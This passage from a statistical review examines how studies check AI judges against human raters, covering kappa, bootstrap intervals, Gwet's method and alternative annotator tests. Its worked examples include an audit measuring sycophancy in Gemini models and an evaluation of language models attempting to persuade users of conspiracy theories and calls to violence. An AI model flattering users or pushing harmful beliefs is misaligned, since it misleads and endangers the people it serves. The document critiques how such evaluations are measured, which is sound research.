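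The experts agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude's labels are about as good as an expert's, but the design of the check makes this result likely. When one expert rejects Claude's label and the other accepts it, Claude agrees with one of them but they disagree with each other. If rejections seldom overlap, Claude's average agreement with the experts must therefore be higher than their agreement with each other. Comparing Claude's labels with labels that experts wrote from scratch would not give Claude this advantage.

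Reviewing existing labels also makes it hard to notice missing ones. This matters for the finding about ignored evidence, because the analysis counts evidence as ignored when the graph has no link showing that the agent used it, and Claude was instructed to leave out links it was uncertain about. The 95.7% is good evidence that the links Claude drew are mostly correct, but much weaker evidence for the 68%.

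### An audit of 24 papers and a checklist

Both studies reported enough detail for a reader to assess the headline figure. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on AI judges and found that such detail is far from standard. Eleven of the papers mainly concerned graded scores, seven choices between two answers, and only three yes-or-no labels. The remaining three used panels of judges or a mixture of datasets. Authors generally chose statistics that suited the type of label, with correlations for graded scores, and agreement, F1 or kappa for choices. But they almost never explained how they handled ties, refusals and invalid answers.

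Rao and Callison-Burch warn against reporting several correlation coefficients for yes-or-no labels. Phi and the four others described earlier are identical for such labels, so listing three of them repeats one piece of evidence while appearing to add more. Spearman's coefficient, for example, is Pearson's calculated on ranks. With only two labels, ranking replaces one pair of numbers with another, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The warning is sound, but the audit does not identify a paper that made this mistake. The papers with several correlations mostly calculated them on graded scores, where the coefficients can differ.

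Kappa does add something to phi, namely the difference in how often the judge and the human say "yes". Let A be the human's "yes" count times the judge's "no" count, and B the judge's "yes" count times the human's "no" count. Then

κ / φ = 2√(AB) / (A + B)

This ratio is 1 if A and B are equal and falls as they move apart. In MHSafeEval, the judge called 80 replies harmful and annotator A called 82, and phi (0.329) and kappa (0.327) are nearly the same. In the combined reference, the judge called 75 replies harmful and the humans called 62, and phi is 0.383 and kappa is 0.342. Comparing the counts directly is simpler than using the gap between phi and kappa, which is a rather indirect measure because it does not show which rater said "yes" more often and disappears when phi is near zero.

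The checklist that Rao and Callison-Burch propose has eleven items. For yes-or-no labels, the most important ones are these:

- Report observed agreement together with kappa, and no more than one of the five equivalent correlations.
- Publish the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall, so that readers can tell a strict judge from a lenient one.
- Say how ties, invalid answers and "cannot assess" verdicts were handled, and how common they were.
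- Say whether the figure pools all decisions or averages over criteria or items.
- If a criterion always receives the same label, report its counts and mark the undefined statistics as not available instead of dropping the criterion.

The third item can change a Landis–Koch label. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items in which the human and the judge both sometimes answer "cannot assess". Leaving out those items gives a kappa of 0.416, which is "moderate". Counting "cannot assess" as "no" gives 0.394, and treating it as a third label gives 0.370, both of which are "fair". Lee and colleagues reported that they took the first approach and excluded neutral answers. Their kappas therefore cover only replies on which the experts gave a non-neutral answer, and these are probably easier to judge than the rest.

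Lee and colleagues also meet the second item by reporting precision and recall. Readers need these figures to work out that the judge flagged most of the replies the experts considered safe.

Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that decisions about the same item tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. This applies to the reasoning study, where the 92.6% figure comes from 2,492 comparisons between experts that cover only 25 records. A confidence interval should come from resampling whole records, not individual labels.

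## A sycophancy audit that rested on 73 responses

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini models. The audit covers 8,830 responses to 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement. In one prompt, a user claims to have invented a new colour and asks to be told it is a breakthrough. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored each response three times, from 1 to 5, on sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal.

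Five people rated 73 of the responses to validate the judge. The judge's kappa with their combined verdict was 0.78, which Keough labels "substantial agreement". Keough's table also gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.00, which runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

### Nine sycophantic responses

Keough chose 73 responses on which the judge's three votes differed widely, not a random sample, so the kappa may not apply to the other 8,757. About three people rated each response, giving 236 ratings in total. Their verdicts were combined into one label per response, so kappa compares 73 pairs of labels. The abstract of the paper's first version gives the number of ratings next to the kappa, which makes the validation look larger than it is.

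The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix:

| | Judge: sycophantic | Judge: not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: sycophantic | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Humans: not sycophantic | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Total | 6 | 67 | 73 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 70 of the 73 responses, or 95.9%. Chance agreement is 81.5%, so kappa is (0.959 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.78. The judge raised no false alarms, but it missed three of the nine sycophantic responses. Its estimated recall is therefore 67%, with a wide exact 95% interval of about 30% to 93% because only nine responses were sycophantic.

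The raters were Keough, three of Keough's relatives and one other person. They did not know which model had written a response, but they were not blind to the study's hypotheses. Keough therefore calls the human ratings a consistency check and does not present them as independent ground truth.

### The withdrawn figure

The first version of the paper also reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 among three main raters. Keough took this to confirm that sycophancy was a well-defined construct, but withdrew the figure in a later version. No grouping of the raters in the released data reproduces it, and the project's statistical report records that the calculation failed. The figure seems to have come from an early draft that used 18 responses and three raters chosen after a fourth, who agreed with no one, had dropped out of the analysis. Leaving out the rater who disagrees most will usually raise kappa,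 however well people agree in general.

The replacement is lower, with Cohen's kappa on the yes-or-no verdict averaging 0.58 across nine of the ten pairs of raters. Keough left out the tenth pair because one rater gave the same label to all 18 responses the pair shared, and describes kappa as undefined in that case. It is undefined only if the other rater also used a single label throughout. Otherwise, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is 0. Counting the pair as 0 lowers the average to 0.52. Both averages are "moderate" on the Landis–Koch scale.

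Agreement on the 1-to-5 scores for sycophancy severity was much weaker, with an average kappa of 0.21 across all ten pairs, the lowest value that counts as "fair". Many of the audit's main results are averages of these scores. For example, without extra safety instructions the average was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The judge's kappa of 0.78 does not validate these averages, because it was calculated only from yes-or-no verdicts.

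The verdict also differs from a measure of severity because it depends on the judge's refusal score. A response that flatters the user but declines the request still passes. Of the 8,830 responses, 1,658 passed with a sycophancy score of 3 or more. The human raters barely separated sycophancy from refusal. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.71 (with refusal reversed so that both ran in the same direction), compared with 0.07 for the judge on the same 73 responses.

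### How much one label changes kappa

With so few positives, a different verdict on one or two responses can change the Landis–Koch label. In the next table, the human labels stay fixed and the judge's labels change.

| Judge's result | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more hits | 8 | 1 | 0 | 98.6% | 0.93 | Almost perfect |
| One more hit | 7 | 2 | 0 | 97.3% | 0.86 | Almost perfect |
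| As reported | 6 | 3 | 0 | 95.9% | 0.78 | Substantial |
| One more miss | 5 | 4 | 0 | 94.5% | 0.69 | Substantial |
| Two more misses | 4 | 5 | 0 | 93.2% | 0.58 | Moderate |
| One false alarm | 6 | 3 | 1 | 94.5% | 0.72 | Substantial |
| Two false alarms | 6 | 3 | 2 | 93.2% | 0.67 | Substantial |

One more miss lowers agreement by only 1.4 percentage points but kappa by 0.09. Kappa would fall less in a more balanced sample. If 36 of the 73 responses were sycophantic and the judge missed three of them, a fourth miss would lower kappa from 0.92 to 0.89.

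The same effect probably explains another result in the first version. The judge's three votes were unanimous on 97.5% of the responses from older models and 97.0% of those from Gemini 3.0, but Fleiss' kappa among the votes fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Keough attributed the drop to subtler sycophancy that was harder to judge. But the votes were unanimous almost equally often, so the drop more likely came from a change in how common each verdict was.

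### How the bootstrap gives an interval

Keough calculated the interval for kappa with the bootstrap, which uses the sample to imitate repeated sampling. A computer draws 73 responses at random from the original 73, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each response keeps its human label and its judge label. The computer calculates kappa for the new set and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form the interval.

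The new sets differ mainly in how many sycophantic responses they contain and how many of those the judge missed. They contain nine sycophantic responses on average, but usually between 4 and 15. About 4.7% of the sets contain none of the three misses, so their kappa is exactly 1. The interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of sets, so its upper limit is 1.00. The true kappa cannot be 1, though, because the judge has already made three mistakes.

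Rao and Callison-Burch prefer the bootstrap to the standard formulas for small samples. The simple formula from the University of York page gives a standard error of 0.125 for the audit, while the width of the bootstrap interval implies about 0.15 (0.58 / 3.92). An interval built from the formula would also be symmetrical and extend past 1.

### Why whole responses should be resampled

Drawing from the 236 individual ratings instead of the 73 responses would treat related ratings as independent, a mistake that Rao and Callison-Burch warn about. The margin of error would shrink by a factor of √(236/73) = 1.8, from about 0.29 to 0.16, even though no responses had been added.

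Keough found the same problem in the main results. The 8,830 responses answer only 350 prompts, about 25 responses per prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of responses per prompt, 25.2, and ρ is the correlation between scores for the same prompt, 0.171, so the design effect is about 5.1. The 8,830 responses therefore carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and Keough warns that the published intervals for the main results are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

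*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems in wireless communications, resampled whole problems to measure agreement among the experts who screened them. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.211, with an interval of 0.169 to 0.252. This interval is about a seventh as wide as Keough's, but it still covers both "slight" and "fair" because the estimate is close to the boundary between them.

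### Choosing a label with Gwet's method

Gwet's method, mentioned earlier for the 1977 data, accounts for this uncertainty when choosing a label. He explains why in AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook. A coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on most scales, but with ten subjects, two raters and two categories it is not significantly different from 0. In his simulations, random ratings sometimes produced coefficients high enough to count as "excellent".

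The method first calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each range. *R/benchmarking.r*, part of Gwet's software package, uses a normal curve centred on the estimate and cut off at −1 and 1. If κ is the estimate, SE its standard error and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal curve below z, the probability that the true value is above a boundary b is

P(above b) = [Φ((κ − b)/SE) − Φ((κ − 1)/SE)] / [Φ((κ + 1)/SE) − Φ((κ − 1)/SE)]

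The label is then the highest one for which this probability is at least 95% at the label's lower boundary. Moons and Vandervieren describe a version that doesn't use the normal curve, in which the probability for each range is the share of bootstrap kappas that fall in it. They recommend 10,000 resamples, each drawing whole subjects with all their ratings.

Both versions give similar results for the audit. The last column comes from the exact probabilities of all possible resamples of the reconstructed confusion matrix.

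| Label | Boundary | Normal curve, SE 0.15 | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 | 40% | 45% |
| Substantial or better | Above 0.60 | 87% | 88% |
| Moderate or better | Above 0.40 | 99% | 98% |

The probability of "substantial or better" is below 95%, so Gwet's method labels the judge "moderate". With the smaller standard error of 0.125, that probability is 92%, so the label is the same. Gwet gives an almost identical example in *irrCAC-benchmarking*, a guide to the package on CRAN. He also labels that example, a coefficient of 0.775 with a standard error of 0.143, "moderate" instead of "substantial".

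Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, applied the method to four language models that assessed clinical trials for risk of bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement with the human consensus, with a coefficient of 0.69 and a standard error of 0.08. In the Landis and Koch table, 0.69 is "substantial", but Vidor and colleagues report "moderate or higher". Even this may be too confident, because they counted their 54 judgments as separate comparisons although the judgments came from only nine trials, six on each, so the standard error is probably too small.

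Gwet's method prevents a small study from getting a high label through luck, but its labels are easy to misread. A judge with a kappa of 0.78 on 73 responses can get the same "moderate" label as a judge with a kappa of 0.50 on several thousand, the first because the estimate is uncertain and the second because agreement is mediocre. Vidor and colleagues use the better wording "moderate or higher", which presents the label as a minimum. The 95% rule is a convention, and Gwet allows researchers to change it.

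### How many responses would be enough

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding how wide an interval they can accept before they collect labels. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a pilot study gives a rough estimate of the number needed:

n = pilot size × (pilot margin / wanted margin)²

With the audit as the pilot, the size is 73 and the margin is 0.29. Without a pilot, researchers can guess the observed and chance agreement and rearrange the University of York formula, with w as the wanted margin:

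n = 1.96² × pₒ(1 − pₒ) / [w²(1 − pₑ)²]

| Wanted margin | Responses, from the audit's interval | Sycophantic responses among them | Responses, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 154 | 19 | 110 |
| ±0.15 | 273 | 34 | 196 |
| ±0.10 | 614 | 76 | 441 |
| ±0.05 | 2,456 | 303 | 1,765 |

The formula gives lower numbers because its standard error is smaller than the one the bootstrap implies. The larger numbers are safer when positives are rare. With about three raters per response, a margin of 0.10 would require roughly 2,000 ratings, more than eight times as many as Keough collected. Reaching "substantial" under Gwet's method would require only about 140 responses if kappa stayed at 0.78.

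Including more sycophantic responses would also help. If half the sample were sycophantic and the judge made errors at the same rates, the formula would require 213 responses for a margin of 0.10 instead of 441. But kappa would be 0.67 instead of 0.78, so the researchers would have to weight the results back to the original mix, as the DSM-5 field trials did. They would also have to look for sycophantic responses among those the judge passed, because a sample of only flagged responses would contain none of the sycophantic responses it missed. They could start with the 1,658 responses that passed despite a high sycophancy score.

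A different coefficient can have a much smaller margin. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark with an expert subset of 600 questions, reports a margin of at most 0.043 for agreement between humans and its AI judge. Scaling the audit's margin to 600 responses gives 0.10, so sample size alone does not explain the difference. *ChemExplain* uses AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses and is less sensitive than kappa to uneven ratings.

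### Does "substantial" still go too far?

Keough is unusually open about the weaknesses of the human validation, disclosing who the raters were, explaining the withdrawn figure and attributing the wide interval to the small sample and the nine positives. The paper describes the 0.78 as "consistent with substantial agreement rather than a precise estimate" and calls for a larger replication with independently recruited raters.

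The evidence still doesn't establish "substantial" agreement, because the result is also consistent with "moderate" and "almost perfect" agreement. The later version nevertheless states that the judge "achieved substantial agreement" and repeats the label in its results table. "At least moderate agreement on the yes-or-no verdict" would fit the data better.

Keough can fairly reply that the paper's central finding, that a refuse-or-comply verdict leaves out most of the variation in sycophancy, does not depend on the human raters. Three other AI judges scored 1,200 of the responses, and each judge's verdicts explained between 33% and 54% of the variation in its own sycophancy scores, compared with 31% for the original judge on the same responses. This is good evidence that the gap is not specific to one model, but much weaker evidence that the scores match what people mean by sycophancy, because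 all four judges used the same scoring instructions and could make the same errors. Testing that match would require independent raters who score severity themselves and agree with one another far better than the 0.21 in this panel.

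## A comparison of 54 AI judges with human–human agreement

The Landis–Koch ranges are the same for every task, although people agree much more easily on some tasks than on others. Researchers can allow for this by comparing a judge's kappa with the agreement between people on the same items. Huang and colleagues did so informally. Their judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71 and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76, so they concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this comparison and applied to 54 language models.

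### How *Judge's Verdict* sorted the judges

The items came from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents a search system found. Three annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and gave 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a failure. The judges scored every answer twice, with differently ordered prompts, and Han and colleagues averaged the two scores. An average can be 0.25 or 0.75, which the annotators could not give, and Han and colleagues do not explain how they handled these scores when calculating kappa.

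The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. Correlation cannot detect a judge that is too strict by a constant amount. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The second test therefore used kappa. It compared each judge's average kappa with the three annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. This put 27 judges in the top tier. The correlation test did not affect that list, because the 18 judges it removed all also failed the kappa test by a wide margin.

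How close a judge had to come depended on a z-score:

z = (κ − μ) / σ

Here κ is the judge's average kappa, μ is the mean of the three human–human kappas, and σ is their standard deviation. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Twenty-three judges met the first criterion and four met the second.

In this formula, σ measures how much kappa varies between pairs of human annotators, not how uncertain the judge's kappa is. Suppose the three human–human kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. Then σ is 0.016, and a judge with a kappa of 0.77 fails with a z-score of −1.8. If they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the average is still 0.80 but σ is 0.041, and the same judge passes with a z-score of −0.7.

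The published z-scores do not follow from the formula either. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human average of 0.801, but its z-score is +0.61. Across the judges, the z-scores change from negative to positive at a kappa of about 0.78. Han and colleagues write that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but in their formula it depends only on the humans.

### A difference of 0.009

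The next table shows seven of the judges, with Landis–Koch labels for the kappas after rounding to two decimals.

| Judge | Kappa | z | Group | Landis–Koch label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent | Almost perfect |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like | Almost perfect |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent | Substantial |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.798 | 0.61 | Human-like | Substantial |
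| Qwen3 30B | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like | Substantial |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like | Substantial |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.626 | −7.42 | Below the top tier | Substantial |

Mixtral 8x22B falls in the "almost perfect" band and Bagel 34B in the "substantial" band, but their kappas differ by only 0.009. If chance agreement was near 0.5, the margin of error for a single kappa on this many items is about 0.026. Comparing two judges on the same items is more precise, but a gap of 0.009 would hardly matter to anyone choosing between them.

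The z-score groups have the same weakness. GPT-4.5 is "human-like" and Bagel 34B is "super-consistent", although GPT-4.5 has the higher kappa. With a cut-off of 0.5 instead of 1, six judges would be super-consistent, and with a cut-off of 1.5, none would be.

The human comparison is much more useful for judges lower on the list. The label "substantial" fits 46 of the 54 judges, with kappas from 0.615 to 0.804. Only half of these 46 reached the top tier, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone which judges came close to human agreement.

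Super-consistency could be a strength or a weakness. Suppose three annotators each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items, but a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them on 90%. If some items have no single correct answer, though, a judge could also exceed human–human agreement by always giving the majority's answer, even when the minority's is reasonable. Han and colleagues discuss both explanations and accept that they cannot tell from their benchmark which is right.

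### Giving the humans the same target

Han and colleagues compared each judge with individual annotators, just as they compared the annotators with one another. Many researchers instead compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median of all the human ratings, but still use agreement between individual annotators as the baseline. This mismatch favours the judge, which usually agrees more with a pooled label than with a single annotator.

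He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the effect on three software engineering datasets. In one of them, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 with the students' median, while the students had 0.23 with one another, so the judge seemed to outperform a person. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised the human figure to 0.40. This removed the judge's apparent lead, although its shortfall of 0.12 is not statistically significant with so few items. In all nine such comparisons across the three datasets, the best judge from the original study scored below the matched human baseline.

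Judges can also look superhuman on the items that people dispute most. On code summaries whose content three raters all scored differently, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha above 0.4 with the median rating, while the raters' agreement with each other was about 0. He and colleagues checked this by treating one human as the judge and selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo. Selecting items on which two people disagree guarantees low agreement between them, so almost any sensible third rater will look good by comparison.

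### The alternative annotator test

Even with a fair baseline, researchers have to decide how large a shortfall they can accept and whether chance could explain the result. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For categorical labels it works like this:

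1. Leave one annotator out. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent annotator.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the absent annotator's, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
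4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer to the other annotators on 5 of 100 items, the absent annotator is closer on 12, and they tie on 83. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 88% and the annotator's is 95%. With an allowance of 0.10, the judge does not win (p = 0.23 in a paired t-test). With an allowance of 0.20, it wins (p = 0.001), even though the annotator's rate is higher.

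A pass therefore means that any shortfall from human performance is probably smaller than the allowance, so a judge can pass and still be worse than a person. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, nearly all the models passed at values above 0.3 and nearly all failed at values below 0.05. The suggested values are largest for judges that replace experts, because experts cost the most, but mistakes on expert tasks often do the most harm. Researchers can choose a smaller allowance for that reason, and Calderon and colleagues accept any value with a reasonable justification.

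Within these limits, the test provides evidence, as a Landis and Koch label cannot, that using the judge instead of another annotator on this task would lose no more than a stated amount. In the original experiments, GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of items when it sorted word associations into 16 types, but it passed because crowd workers agreed with one another on only 33%. When it compared pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items but failed against all three experts. The second sample was smaller, which also made passing harder.

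The basic version does not correct for chance. On one set of news summaries, human raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral's 7B model was the only one that gave the top score about as often. It passed easily, even though its scores across all four aspects of the summaries had a correlation of just 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the items when one label is this common.

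Trying many judges also raises the risk that one passes by chance. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated exam grading, found that for 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test. But the researchers tried about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. The correction in step 4 covers the number of annotators, not the number of judges, so a combination selected from many should pass again on new items before anyone relies on it.

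In practice, the test can be small. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how to describe the inner workings of language models, used three graduate students and 50 items for each of its two judges. One judge won against all three students and the other against two. With three annotators, a judge must win against at least two to pass, so a single comparison can decide the outcome.

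### A version that doesn't need the same annotators

The original test requires individual annotators who each label many items, so it can't be used when a large crowd contributes a few labels each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead draws three human labels for each item and replaces one at random with the judge's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap, and repeats this on resampled items. The judge passes if the fall in alpha is very probably no more than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. The judge may therefore lower alpha by up to 0.02 if the human alpha is 0.80, and by up to 0.08 if it is 0.20.

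Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. One dataset had independent correct answers, so they could check whether the judges that passed were also accurate. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone, although it comes from simple image labels, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt.

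The sliding allowance can let a random judge pass when people barely agree. A judge that answers at random, using each label as often as the humans do, takes part in two of the three pairs of raters. Both of those pairs agree only by chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. The loss is 2α/3 and the allowance is 0.1(1 − α), so the random judge stays within the allowance whenever the human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations that also include sampling error, random judges started to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. They call this level "fair", as Landis and Koch would, but here the simulations give a reason for requiring it.

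### How a clinical benchmark accepted its grader

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, wrote their own acceptance rule. Their grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, decides whether an answer to a medical question meets each criterion on a list. Three senior physicians checked 1,296 of these decisions on 159 answers. Zhao and colleagues compared the grader with the physicians' majority vote, and each physician with the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. The grader and the physicians were therefore compared with similar reference judgments.

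The grader was acceptable if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their mean.

| Macro F1 | Grader | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Physicians' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 0.930 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.904 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.801 |
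| Critical errors | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.930 |

The grader comfortably met the first condition because it scored higher overall than any of the physicians. This comparison is much easier to interpret than 0.930 on its own.

The second condition is a poor safeguard. A wide interval is more likely to include the physicians' mean, so a researcher who collects less data is more likely to accept a weak grader. The alternative annotator test instead requires enough data to show that a judge's shortfall is small. Zhao and colleagues applied their rule only to the overall score, but the grader would also pass on critical errors. Its score there, 0.906, is slightly below the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, about 0.911, but its interval of 0.825 to 0.970 is wide enough to include their mean.

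The grader needs a stricter check on critical errors than on the other criteria, because the benchmark gives no points for an answer that contains one. Zhao and colleagues support automated grading as an approximation, not as a replacement for physicians' decisions. Their general caution is appropriate, since they checked the grader on answers from only one model and not on the simpler written cases that account for almost half of the benchmark's points.

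*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a looser standard and accepted its judges because their kappas fell within the range found between pairs of experts. For one of the three scores, the judge's kappa was 0.82 and the expert pairs' kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge matched only the pair that agreed least. Adding an expert can widen this range but never narrow it, so the standard becomes easier to meet as the panel grows.

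### When the experts barely agree

The main objection to all these methods is that matching humans means little when the humans disagree. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that reviews "skills", packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. Two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the skills, was only 0.30.

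The system had an intraclass correlation of 0.449 with the experts' average score. Hou and colleagues emphasise that this exceeds the human baseline, but the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score. A third expert as reliable as the first two would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.36 with that average. The system's remaining lead of 0.09 is small compared with the 95% interval for its correlation (0.25 to 0.61).

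The lead also disappears with a different statistic. The experts and the system sorted the skills into four levels of readiness for release. Weighted kappa was 0.270 between the experts but 0.215 between the system and the experts' consensus. Both values are "fair" on the Landis–Koch scale. For skills that help with academic writing, the intraclass correlation between the system and the experts was −0.567, so the system tended to give low scores to the skills the experts rated highly. A comparison with experts who agree this poorly cannot establish that a judge is good enough to decide which skills are safe to release.

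### Items with several defensible answers

Agreement can be low even when no rater has made a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine items for which more than one rating is reasonable. For instance, a comment may be toxic in one cultural context and harmless in another. A rater who has to choose one answer cannot record that both are defensible, and a majority vote then turns these forced choices into a single label that is treated as correct.

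Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose "toxic" for a comment and 60 choose "not toxic". If all 60 firmly reject "toxic", 40% of the raters consider it a reasonable answer. If 30 of the 60 think either answer would do, 70% consider it reasonable. A website that removes comments when at least half the raters find "toxic" reasonable would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the recorded votes are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices cannot recover the raters' full views unless the options cover every combination of answers they might consider reasonable.

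This can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. In a test with real toxicity ratings and five judges, the usual comparison with majority labels selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the method Guerdan and colleagues propose. The size of the loss depends on the assumed probability that a rater who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. The original raters had never said whether they would, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of probabilities. Up to 20%, the usual method chose the best judge. At 30%, it chose Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions to keep or remove a comment matched those implied by the human ratings 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

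Mistral Small's rate was 6% when that probability was zero and 100% when it was 40%. It probably flagged nearly every comment, so it looked better as the definition of toxic widened to include nearly every comment. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of judge can depend on how raters handle ambiguity, but weaker evidence about how often that happens in practice.

### Clearer rubrics or a record of the disagreement

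One way to address low human agreement is to improve the rubric. Hou and colleagues attribute their experts' disagreement partly to the lack of practice sessions before rating, and plan to add example skills for each level. They also found that the rubric for academic writing wrongly counts ordinary scientific hedging as a sign of machine-written text, which they have not yet corrected. They have revised other parts of the rubric but have not yet tested the changes.

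Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an answer such as "maybe" for raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. Researchers can also give less weight to a measure that remains unreliable. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) kept its score for how well an agent planned to check its own explanation for qualitative analysis, but advised against using it as a headline result, because the judge's kappa with the humans was 0.48 and agreement between the humans was also comparatively low.

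A clearer rubric helps when raters have understood the task differently. If they understood it and still disagree for good reasons, stricter instructions may only hide the disagreement. The alternative is to keep the distribution of ratings by collecting several per item and checking whether the judge gives each answer about as often as people do. Omar and colleagues offer two versions of their test for this purpose. One runs the test separately within each group of annotators, such as a demographic group, so that a judge cannot pass by agreeing only with the largest group. The other rejects a judge that raises agreement too much as well as one that lowers it too much. A "super-consistent" judge could fail this second version, which would be appropriate in a study of how people's opinions differ but strange when checking answers against a reference.

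## A persuasion evaluation and the rates a judge reports

Most evaluations use an AI judge to estimate how often a model does something and to compare that rate between models. A judge can agree well with people on a validation sample and still report a rate several times too high. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests how often language models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. In each conversation, one model argued for a statement, such as a conspiracy theory or a call to violence, and a second played a sceptical user. An AI judge labelled whether each of the first model's messages was an attempt to persuade, and another AI system flagged refusals. The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories.

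### How three researchers checked the judge

Three researchers labelled a selection of messages, and Kowal and colleagues compared the judge with their majority vote.

| Category | Agreement | Kappa, judge and majority | F1 | Fleiss' kappa among the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Benign facts | 79% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Benign opinions | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
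| Controversial | 81% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Harmful | 77% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

They call the overall kappa of 0.66 "substantial", citing Landis and Koch, and conclude that the results give confidence in using the judge for "large-scale automated evaluation".

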